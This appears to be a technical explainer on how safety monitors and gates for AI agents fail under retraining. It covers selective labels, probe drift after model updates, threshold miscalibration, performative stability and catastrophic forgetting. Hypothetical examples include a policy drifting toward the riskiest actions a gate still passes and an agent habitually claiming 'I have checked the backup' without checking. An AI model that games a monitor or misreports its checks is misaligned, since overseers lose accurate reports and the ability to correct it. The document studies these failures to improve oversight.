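Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The standard example is bail, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. A gate limits a monitor's data in the same way, because a blocked command never runs and so produces no outcome to record.

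Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands. The gate blocks 100 and lets 900 run, of which 18 do harm. Without the gate, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if all the blocked commands were harmless, to 11.8%, if all of them were harmful. More logs from the same gate will not narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar ranges for tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

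*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the two assumptions normally needed to get a single answer from such data. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to what the outcome would be. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Human judges often violate the first assumption because they notice things that are not in the file. A gate that uses only recorded inputs satisfies the first assumption but violates the second by design, because anything at or above the threshold has no chance of running.

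The second condition is harder to work around. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on these data estimates the risk of cases that someone allowed to proceed, which may differ from the risk of all cases. The usual correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that rarely appear in the data, but it can't help with kinds that never appear. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use disagreements between decision-makers, since a lenient judge releases some of the people a strict judge would detain. This method doesn't work for a single gate with a fixed threshold, because there is no more lenient gate to let through some of the cases it blocks.

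Suppose that 60 of the 100 blocked commands would have done harm. A developer who retrains the monitor has three obvious ways to handle them, all of them bad:

- If the logs record the blocked commands as harmless because nothing went wrong, the new monitor learns to let them through. Harmful commands rise from 18 to 78 per thousand.
- If the logs record them all as harmful, the new monitor learns a risk of 100% instead of 60% and keeps the old monitor's false alarms.
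- If the developer leaves them out, the new monitor has to guess their risk from commands that scored lower.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose something close to the second option. Where experts almost always make the same decision, they use that decision as the label. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know the answer. But a gate is perfectly consistent even when it is wrong, so its consistency is not evidence of expertise.

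De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a risk model on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where outcomes were available only for calls that staff had decided to investigate. The model also gave low risk scores to most of the calls that staff had confidently dismissed. The researchers then simulated a much sharper selection, in which only calls with a very high estimated chance of investigation kept their outcomes. This time the model did poorly on the dismissed calls, and testing it on the investigated ones did not reveal the problem. The damage therefore depends on how sharply selection cuts off the data, and a gate with a fixed threshold cuts them off very sharply.

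When human reviewers follow up an alarm, they learn a lot about false alarms and little about misses, whereas the logs of an unreviewed gate show misses but no false alarms. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-checking system in which analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. If the system missed 20 problems among the cleared cases, the analysts will find one on average.

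When a monitor blocks actions that score above a threshold, the developer does not see how those actions would have turned out, and so cannot check the monitor's scores in that range. The missing outcomes do not affect the monitor's ranking or calibration until someone retrains it, but retraining without them can damage both. Rescaling the scores, adding features or collecting more data under the same threshold cannot supply the missing information. The developer needs outcomes or reliable labels for some of the blocked actions.

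Even without a gate, a monitor can stop detecting failures if its training data lacks bad examples. In one run by Huang and colleagues, a round of training data happened to contain no failures. After retraining on it, the classifier accepted all 36 failures of the next policy. The version from before the first round would have rejected them.

### The monitor's inputs change meaning

Some monitors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Further training changes those activations, so a pattern that once indicated danger may now indicate something else, or the same danger may produce a different pattern.

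Even a uniform shift in scores can greatly change a probe's error rates. Suppose its scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, its scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve four units higher, and the threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts. The probe then misses about 5% of harmful ones. If an update raises all the scores by 1.3 and the threshold stays the same, the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts. If the update lowers them by 1.3, false alarms almost disappear, but the probe misses 35% of harmful prompts. The AUROC is the same in all three cases because the two curves move together.

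Shire and Kim found shifts like this after ordinary model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group. In the second group of nine, which used other kinds of update and a different prompt format, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. Resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% throughout the first group, without any new labels.

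Other updates can also damage ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals on two language models. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely made little difference. Fine-tuning it on new examples lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those for refusals the least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 for standard probes after one model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

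The information was usually still present in the updated models. When Duan trained new probes on them, the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to learn a mapping between the old and new activations, so that the old probe could still be used. In one set of tests, this *realignment* repaired all 111 of the failures that needed it. A failure counted as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

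That standard does not cover the threshold. Shire and Kim found that realignment preserved ranking, but with one common way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. A developer may therefore have to realign the probe and then reset its threshold. A monitor can drift this much even without being trained against, since none of these updates involved training against the probes.

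Monitors that read text can lose calibration in the same way. Suppose an agent used to write "I have checked the backup" only after checking it, but training has made it write the phrase habitually, even when it hasn't checked. A monitor that treats the phrase as a sign of safety will underestimate the risk. Retraining the monitor can fix this if something else in the text still indicates whether the agent checked. Otherwise the monitor needs another source of information, such as the log of files the agent opened.

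### Calibrated on average, wrong at the threshold

A monitor can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about actions that score just below a gate's threshold, where accuracy matters most. Suppose the gate blocks scores of 0.2 and above. Of the 1,000 actions that pass, 900 have a score of 0.05 and 100 have a score of 0.15. The monitor predicts 45 harmful actions in the first group and 15 in the second, or 60 in total. Each group actually contains 30, so the total is correct, but actions scored 0.15 are harmful twice as often as predicted.

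The predicted total is exactly right, and the expected calibration error is only 0.03. But actions just below the threshold do harm 30% of the time, twice as often as predicted and more often than the gate is supposed to allow. The total is still right because the monitor's overestimates for the many low-risk actions offset its underestimates for the few risky ones.

Errors near the threshold also tend to matter more over time. If riskier actions earn more reward, a policy trained behind a gate will favour the riskiest ones that still pass. Suppose the group just below the threshold grows from 100 to 500 actions while the harm rate in each group stays the same. The monitor now predicts 100 harmful actions, but about 167 occur. The gate also blocks actions above the threshold, so a developer who refits the scores there has outcomes only for actions below it.

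A low average calibration error does not show that a monitor is useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a predictor that assigns the overall base rate to every case has an expected calibration error of zero. If it were used as a gate, it would have to block every case or none, because they all get the same score.

### Changing a population and learning from it

The more a gate intervenes, the less can be learned from its logs about what the agent would do without it. In the example of the 1,000 commands, the gate blocked 10%, and the possible values for the overall harm rate spanned ten percentage points. If it had blocked 30%, they would have spanned thirty.

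Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a more general version of this trade-off. They consider a model trained on a sample of n cases, of which up to m change in response to its predictions in each round. The developer retrains on the changed sample and wants to know how well the latest model would do on the original population. Their bound on its extra error includes the term

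C × (m/n)^(1/p) × (g^(T−1) − 1)/(g − 1)

Here T is the model's position in the sequence, C is a constant, and p depends on the measure of distance between distributions. The growth factor g equals ε × (1 + a), where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model and a measures how much the refitted model changes when the data change.

The term is zero for the first model because none of its training data have changed yet. After that, it grows with the share of cases that react, m/n. A larger sample does not remove it if the same share keeps reacting. The last factor never exceeds 2 if g is 0.5, however often the developer retrains, but it reaches 113 by the eleventh model if g is 1.5.

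Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which changes who stays unemployed. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, at least one recorded detail changed within two weeks for 1,816 of them, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the model's loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this, and the changed cases for the other 0.29. This bound is weak, since always predicting 50% would give a loss of only 0.69.

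This bound applies to a wider population that has not reacted to the predictions. Rodemann and colleagues prove separate bounds for a population that does react. Those bounds must allow for a very unlucky case in which the sample changes to fit the predictions while the wider population changes to contradict them. A monitor could then look excellent in a pilot and fail on release. When the wider population will react, they recommend keeping the first model, which has the tightest bound, and using later samples to estimate how many people will react to it.

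That advice is less suitable for a monitor whose policy is still training, because it covers the population's reaction to a single release. A policy in training keeps changing, so the first monitor may soon be scoring activations or behaviour that it was never trained on. The bounds also assume that the loss is strongly convex, with a single, well-defined minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks. They limit how large the error could be but don't show that it grows with each round of retraining.

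## When repeated retraining settles on a fixed point

If a developer keeps retraining a monitor on the data from its latest deployment, the successive monitors might approach a performatively stable one, alternate between two extremes, or drift further away each time. The outcome depends on how much a change in the monitor shifts the data, and on how much a change in the data alters the next monitor.

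### The contraction theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved the first general result about this process. It needs one condition on the data and two on the loss.

The condition on the data limits their *sensitivity*, ε. If the parameters of two monitors are a distance d apart, the distributions they induce must be at most εd apart in *earth mover's distance*. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

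The loss must be γ-*strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards in θ at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, and so has a single minimum. It must also be β-*jointly smooth*, meaning its slope in θ changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data.

Write G(θ) for the monitor that a developer gets by retraining on the data from monitor θ. Under these conditions,

distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

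If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two monitors to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the only stable monitor from any starting point.

Suppose two deployed monitors are a distance d apart, so their data are at most εd apart. Because the loss is smooth, switching from one dataset to the other changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The slope was zero at the old minimum, so it is now at most βεd there. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so the new minimum is at most βεd/γ away.

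In the coin example with ε = 0.2, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2. Each round of retraining reduced the distance between θ and 0.25 to a fifth of its previous value.

Convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. Cutting the initial error to a hundredth takes 3 rounds if the factor is 0.2, 7 if it is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies a method that predicts a range of outcomes meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate, and finds that the same factor determines whether the method can give valid guarantees.

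The stable monitor is also close to the performatively optimal one if the feedback is weak. Let L be the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a case or its outcome. Then

distance between stable and optimal ≤ 2Lε/γ

To see why, call this distance d. On the stable monitor's data, the optimal monitor's loss is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable monitor's, because the stable monitor minimises loss on that data. Switching to the optimal monitor's own data can lower its loss by at most Lεd. With each monitor judged on its own data, the optimal monitor's loss must be no higher than the stable one's, so γd²/2 can be no larger than Lεd, which gives the bound. In the coin example, with θ limited to between 0 and ½ so that every prediction is a valid probability, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

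The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited data and finds the exact minimum each time. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues required εβ/γ to be below ½, and the sample size they required grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten numbers describing each case and its outcome, halving the tolerated error multiplies the required sample by 1,024. Later work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, and by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, showed that small gradient steps, with a new deployment after each one, also converge whenever εβ/γ is below 1.

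Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on 18,357 real credit records with simulated applicant reactions. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted chance of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and did not settle when they reacted strongly. The theorem's condition held only at the weakest setting, ε = 0.01, so a developer could not have used the theorem to predict what would happen at the stronger settings.

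The condition is harder to meet when several monitors judge the same agent, since each one changes the data the others learn from. According to Farina and Perdomo's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Narang and colleagues showed that retraining is guaranteed to converge if the squares of the individual factors add up to less than 1. Four monitors with a factor of 0.5 each just fail this test, although any one of them would settle quickly if it alone affected its data.

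### What happens without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues constructed a counterexample for each condition. In each, the model is a single number θ, and the outcome y depends on θ.

The first loss, βyθ, is smooth and convex but not strongly convex. Here θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. Because the loss is linear in θ, retraining moves θ to one end of its range, to −1 if y is positive and to 1 if y is negative. Each move reverses the sign of y, so θ alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The stable point is 0, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point, however small ε is.

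The second loss is strongly convex but has a kink where its slope changes abruptly. Retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 when ε = 0.1. Weaker feedback (a smaller ε) makes the jumps larger.

In the third example, the loss meets both conditions, but the feedback is too strong. The loss is (y − θ)² and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ. Here β equals γ, so the critical value of ε is 1. When ε is 1, every retrained model predicts one more than the last, and no stable point exists. When ε is 1.5, there is a stable point at −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, which are increasingly far from it.

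Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one stable point exists however strong the feedback, provided that ε is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters have fixed limits. A developer may still be unable to reach a stable monitor by retraining, even though one exists.

Many real monitors do not meet the strong convexity condition. Farina and Perdomo point out that squared loss and log loss, the two most common choices, are not strongly convex for every case unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. A linear probe with such a penalty meets the condition, but a language model fine-tuned as a monitor does not, because a neural network's loss is generally not even convex in its parameters.

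### A gate that never settles

The remaining counterexample removes the limit on sensitivity and works much like a gate. For θ between 0 and 1, the outcome y is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The loss is (y − θ)².

Let θ be a monitor's predicted risk for one kind of command, which always does harm if it runs. A gate blocks the command when θ reaches a threshold of τ = ½. If the first monitor predicts a risk of 1, the gate blocks every such command, no harm occurs, and the log contains only harmless outcomes. A monitor retrained on this log predicts 0, so the gate lets the commands through and they all do harm. The next monitor predicts 1 again. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely, and no prediction is stable under retraining.

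The performatively optimal prediction is exactly ½. At that value, the gate blocks every command, so no harm occurs and the monitor's squared error is 0.25. A lower prediction would increase the error because the commands would run and cause harm, and a higher one would increase it because the outcome would still be 0. The optimal prediction therefore matches neither the probability of harm with the gate, which is 0, nor the probability without it, which is 1.

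The cycle arises because the monitor is learning to predict harm that the gate has already prevented. If reviewers could label each blocked command by what it would have done, they would label it "harmful" in every round. The monitor would then settle on predicting 1, and the gate would keep blocking.

Without such labels, a developer might train only on commands that ran. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can skew retraining and undermine the guarantee of convergence. The paper proposes setting a plausible range for the probability of harm in the missing cases, then minimising the worst loss that any value in the range would produce. Repeated retraining with this objective stays within a bounded distance of the true stable point. To set the range for blocked commands, the developer would need outside evidence, such as a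 test in an isolated copy of the system.

Sharp thresholds are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which step in when a pupil's score falls below a cutoff, and the pupil's chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. They think the contraction theorem does not apply to such decisions.

Retraining may be more stable for a gate that judges a wide variety of commands than for the one in the example. A small change in the monitor affects only commands that score close to the threshold τ, so the data as a whole can change gradually. The sensitivity depends on how many commands score near the threshold and how much harm they do. Training a policy behind the gate is likely to increase the sensitivity, because training pushes more commands towards the threshold.

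### Retraining towards a stable signal

The contraction theorem protects against any response within the limit ε, including the worst one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gets more precise results by assuming a particular form of response. For each kind of case, the observed harm is

s + b × predicted risk

The *stable signal* s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the monitor. For a safety monitor, it is the harm that would occur if the monitor predicted no risk and nobody intervened. As before, b is negative if warnings prevent harm.

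Hardt's developer fits the predictions f by minimising the average of

(f − outcome)² + δf²

The second term is a form of *regularisation*, a penalty on large values, and δ sets its strength. For a given average outcome, the best prediction is that average divided by 1 + δ. Retraining therefore follows the rule

next prediction = (s + b × current prediction)/(1 + δ)

The fixed point is s/(1 + δ − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the deviation from it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining converges from every starting point if b lies strictly between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Outside that range, it doesn't converge unless it starts at the fixed point.

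Suppose a kind of command would do harm 40% of the time without intervention, so s = 0.4, and the first monitor correctly predicts that rate. The table shows what Hardt's formula gives in three cases, with any negative harm rate set to zero.

| Feedback b | Penalty δ | Next predictions after 0.4 | Final prediction | Actual harm at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
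| −1.2 | 0 | 0, 0.4, 0 | never settles | alternates between 0 and 0.4 |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.267, 0.053 | 0.148 | 0.222 |

In the first case, the warnings are moderately effective. The predictions alternate between too high and too low, with a smaller error each time, and the final one is accurate. In the second case, people react so strongly that a warning of 40% eliminates the harm. The retrained monitor then predicts no risk, people stop intervening, and the harm returns. The gate produces the same cycle, but through a threshold instead of a gradual response.

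The penalty makes the third case converge, but the monitor then understates the risk. It predicts 14.8%, while the actual harm rate is 22.2%, or 1 + δ times as high. People also intervene less because the prediction is too low. Without the penalty, there is a stable point at 18.2%, where the prediction would be accurate and harm would be lower, but retraining never reaches it.

A developer who knows b can calculate that stable point and deploy it directly. Hardt also gives a way to estimate b from successive monitors. Multiplying the deployed scores by 1.5 in every round would not work, because people would react to the larger scores and the cycle would return.

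Hardt emphasises that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. If b is the same for every kind of command, the final predictions are all the same multiple of s, so they rank the commands correctly by underlying danger. This holds even for strong positive feedback, given enough regularisation. If clicks on a website depend 90% on how the site ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality. A correct ranking is enough for a website deciding what to show first, but not for a gate, which compares the score with a fixed threshold and so depends on the score's size.

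The order can also change if b varies between kinds of command. Suppose that, without warnings, deletions would do harm 40% of the time and downloads 30%. Warnings are very effective for deletions (b = −0.9) and have no effect on downloads (b = 0). Without a penalty, the monitor settles at 0.4/1.9, or 21%, for deletions and 30% for downloads. Both figures match the harm that occurs with the monitor in place, but they would mislead anyone who used them to decide which warnings to remove.

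Hardt also considers rescaling the scores to a fixed overall size after each round. With positive feedback of any strength, the scores then converge to the correct ranking unless they start as the exact reverse of the signal. The theorem doesn't cover negative feedback, which is the usual case for safety monitors. For example, with a signal of strength 1 and b = −2, a monitor that starts with the correct ranking reverses it in the next round and restores it in the round after that.

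These results all hold however the mix of cases changes, as long as every kind keeps appearing. A gate or a training penalty can stop some kinds from appearing. The monitor must also be flexible enough to fit each kind separately, so that a change in the mix affects only how much weight each kind gets. The monitor in the earlier file-deletion example could not do this, so s changed with the mix of deletions. Hardt shows that if s changes and the feedback stays within the limit, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining, but the monitor settles only if s and b settle.

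### Retraining on a monitor's own labels

Some monitors learn partly from labels that an earlier version produced, as the grocery-sorting classifier of Huang and colleagues does. Hardt analyses a similar loop, in which a language model trains on a mixture of real text and its own output. The real text acts as the stable signal.

The same calculation applies to a monitor's labels. Suppose people correctly label 10% of each new batch, and the current monitor labels the rest by sampling from its predicted probabilities. If the developer retrains only on the latest batch, the error shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. If people label none of the batch, retraining leaves the monitor and its initial errors unchanged.

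Keeping all the old data makes correction much slower. If the developer adds each batch to a growing pool, the error eventually falls in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. This favours retiring old machine-made labels, although the calculation assumes unlimited data and ignores the extra noise from a smaller training set.

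### Finding a stable monitor can be intractable

When retraining fails, another search method might still find the stable point, but no efficient method works for every problem unless a large family of apparently hard problems, called PPAD, is easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves this by showing that finding an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete*. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a generally efficient way to find it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game that no player would gain by changing alone.

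The problem becomes hard in general just above εβ/γ = 1, at a point that depends on the required accuracy. For a tolerated error of 0.001 on the paper's scale, it is already hard at about 1.07. Slightly above 1, some methods still work efficiently where ordinary retraining can fail, but this range narrows as the required accuracy rises.

The proof needs only a squared loss and a linear response, but Anagnostides and colleagues restrict every parameter to between 0 and 1, so Hardt's simple formula for the fixed point doesn't apply. Finding the stable point of a linear response without limits only requires solving a set of linear equations. The limits mean that one also has to work out which parameters end up at 0 or 1, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

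They also consider a developer who can learn about the response only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining on its data produces. In the worst case, the number of trials this developer needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method they use. This lower bound doesn't rely on an unproved assumption about computation.

These are worst cases, and a particular monitor may be much easier to stabilise. A developer could also try to get below 1 by adding regularisation, which increases γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful equilibria. The third row of the table above shows a milder version of this problem, in which the penalty moved the stable point from an accurate prediction to one that was too low.

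### Random mixtures of monitors

Farina and Perdomo get around the hardness result by no longer requiring a single stable monitor. The developer instead keeps several monitors and picks one at random for each case. This mixture is stable if no single monitor would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. The developer would then have no reason, based on those data, to replace the mixture with a single monitor.

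They find such mixtures with *no-regret learning*. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen with hindsight for the same data. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round falls towards zero, whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer deploys the models from such an algorithm and then mixes all T of them equally, on average

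loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the best single model on the same data + regret/T

The theorem places no restriction on how the data respond. They can jump at a threshold, reverse direction or react with any strength.

The proof works because the guarantee of a no-regret algorithm holds even if an adversary chooses each round's data after seeing the learner's model, so it also covers data that react to the model. The guarantee applies directly to the cases the developer sampled. But each case comes from the distribution that the current model induces, so the sampling errors average out to zero over many repetitions, and only the regret remains.

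Ordinary retraining qualifies if the developer fits each monitor to all the data so far, not just the latest data, a method called *follow-the-leader*. With a strongly convex loss, the mixture's distance from stability then shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, where T is the number of deployments. For losses that are only convex, gradient descent gives a rate of 1/√T, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many deployments.

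Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell applied no-regret learning to a related loop in imitation learning in 2011. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, but its mistakes take it into situations that the expert's data don't cover. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, adds the answers to all the earlier data and retrains. If the policies can fit the combined data well, at least one of them will perform well in the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger relies on an expert who can label any situation, but a gate's logs have no equivalent labels for blocked commands.

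Deploying a new monitor can take more resources than collecting data, so Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, look for a stable mixture with as few deployments as possible. Each deployment in their method rules out part of the space of possible models. For a convex loss with d parameters, the number of deployments grows roughly as d × log(1/a), where a is the tolerated distance from stability. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when a is below 1/d. This number of deployments is reasonable for a monitor with a few adjustable numbers, such as the scale and offset of its scores, but for a network with a million parameters it would be at least something like a million, even if the loss were convex.

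The guarantee requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss, 1 − (z − θ)², in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼. The theorems therefore do not guarantee a stable mixture for neural-network monitors. Even with a convex loss, exact stability may be unattainable, though mixtures can come arbitrarily close to it.

When εβ/γ is at most 1 and the other conditions of the contraction theorem hold, the developer can stop randomising and use a single monitor whose parameters are the average of those in the mixture the method finds. This monitor is stable to the same accuracy as the mixture. The approach works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail, and avoids its slowdown just below 1.

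The gate is an example of a stable mixture. Under follow-the-leader, a monitor that first predicts 0 goes on to predict 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.429. The predictions approach 0.5, but the gate keeps alternating between blocking the command and allowing it.

An equal mixture of 0 and 1 is far from stable. The monitor is wrong every time, so its average loss is 1, whereas a constant prediction of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data. An equal mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly stable, because its loss is 0.2601, only about 0.01 more than the constant prediction's loss. But the gate allows the command whenever the system picks 0.49, and harm still occurs half the time.

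Averaging the two monitors gives a single monitor that predicts ½, which blocks every command and is performatively optimal. It isn't stable, because a developer who retrained on its harmless log would get a prediction of 0. The averaging theorem doesn't apply here because the threshold is sharp. Farina and Perdomo note that, in this example, the mixture becomes performatively optimal in the limit. Its loss approaches 0.25, the same as the single monitor's, although the single monitor prevents all the harm and the mixture prevents half of it.

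The developer could make the mixture safer by using 0.51 for 90% of commands. Harm would then fall to 10%, but the mixture would no longer be close to stable. A constant prediction of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.09 on the new data, compared with 0.26 for the mixture. Retraining on those data would therefore lower the predicted risk, and the gate would start letting the commands through again.

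## Fixed points that are stable but unsafe or useless

A stable monitor makes the best predictions on the data that its own deployment produces. This is a weak guarantee if those data contain no failures, or if the people labelling them cannot recognise the harm.

Stability does not even guarantee a low loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk of all. This happens in the coin example when μ = 0 and ε = 0.6. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ approaches 0, where the monitor predicts a 50% risk for every command and has a loss of 0.25. With θ = ½, it would predict harm for every suspicious command and no routine one, and would be right 80% of the time, with a loss of 0.2.

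A developer would probably notice a monitor that predicts 50% for everything. The failures in this section are harder to notice, because the monitor's loss on its own data is low.

### The silent monitor

Suppose training has removed all of a policy's failures. Every new label is "harmless", so the monitor's best prediction is that nothing is risky. If the policy still behaves well under this monitor, the monitor is stable, and it is performatively optimal because its loss is zero. But it would not detect a failure if one occurred. The grocery-sorting classifier of Huang and colleagues got close to this state after one round of training data without failures.

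The monitor flags nothing as long as its data contains no failures. This does little damage if the policy never changes, but if the policy is still training, the monitor no longer discourages the old failures.

This kind of forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same parameters to score every state. Thousands of updates on safe states can therefore also change the risk score for a cliff edge that the robot no longer visits. A lookup table with a separate entry for each state would keep its high score for the cliff edge until the robot went back there.

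Keeping all the old data is of limited help because training rarely samples the failures. If a buffer of 10 million steps contains 1,000 failures, only about one in 313 random training batches of 32 steps will include one. A buffer that keeps only the latest million steps will eventually contain no failures.

### Forgetting and relearning

If the policy drifts back to its old failures, they return to the training data, the monitor relearns them, the policy is pushed away from them again, and the cycle restarts. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. A large negative reward for catastrophes doesn't break the cycle, because it has no effect once the examples have left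 the training data.

Adventure Seeker is a very simple game built to show the problem. A player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves about 0.01 to the left or right each turn. The reward is higher further up the slope, but a player who goes past either end falls off. The DQN soon learned to avoid falling. With further training, its policy collapsed into always moving right, and it fell again. In Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN never stopped failing and settled at a constant rate of catastrophes.

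Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a separate monitor that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the last k states go into a "danger" buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a "safe" buffer. Each update of the monitor draws half its examples from each buffer, so old catastrophes always make up a large part of its training data. The monitor's score, multiplied by λ, lowers the DQN's estimate of future reward.

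In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed k = 20. With a shorter window, the monitor in unsuccessful runs gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole up. Lipton and colleagues also tried simply showing the DQN more of its past catastrophes, which did not help. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before.

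The fixed mixture leaves the scores uncalibrated, as in the method of Ju and colleagues. If 1% of states are actually dangerous, a score of 0.5 from such a monitor corresponds to a risk of 1%. This matters less for a training penalty, since the developer chooses λ anyway, but a gate with a fixed threshold would block far too much. The danger buffer also works best when the dangers stay the same, as the ends of the slope do, because it has no examples of new kinds of failure.

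In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to predict whether a robot will fail at its task. To limit forgetting without storing any episodes, they refit only the monitor's last layer after each episode and pull it towards its pre-deployment values. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task and the policy's parameters changed without warning. After a change, a monitor that never updated had an AUROC of 0.536, close to chance, while the updated one reached 0.656. The updated monitor was still weak, but it kept learning, which was possible because it blocked nothing and so every episode ended with a known outcome.

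### The over-cautious monitor

A gate removes the evidence that could correct its own false alarms. Take a kind of command that does harm 5% of the time, which the developer would be willing to accept. The agent tries it ten times, and the gate blocks it for good if two or more of the trials do harm. The probability of this is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 8.6%

Out of 1,000 such kinds of command, the gate blocks about 86. The blocked kinds have an average recorded harm rate of 21%, four times the true rate, and it stays there because they never run again. The other 914 keep running, so their recorded rates approach 5%. An audit of the commands that still run would find nothing wrong with the monitor.

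Mistakes in the other direction are easier to correct. A command that does harm 30% of the time has a 15% chance of passing the same test, but it then keeps running, and the harm it does shows up in the log. Repeating the test on every new batch of ten trials would catch it. But this would also block more than half of the 1,000 acceptable kinds within eight batches, and eventually all of them.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which once sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. They argue that people and organisations can look risk-averse simply because they repeat what worked and drop what did not. Slower learning reduces the bias, but the learner then sticks with bad options for longer. In the example, the gate could wait for fifty trials, then block a kind of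 command if ten or more had failed. It would wrongly block only about one in 6,000 acceptable kinds. But a kind with a 30% risk would do harm an average of 15 times, instead of three, before the gate decided.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias occurs even if a bad first impression only makes the learner try something less often, as a training penalty does, instead of blocking it completely. In one example, payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141. By Denrell's formula, it would be −0.235 if the learner stopped after a negative average. The bias fades as the learner takes more samples, which may still happen under a training penalty but cannot under a permanent block.

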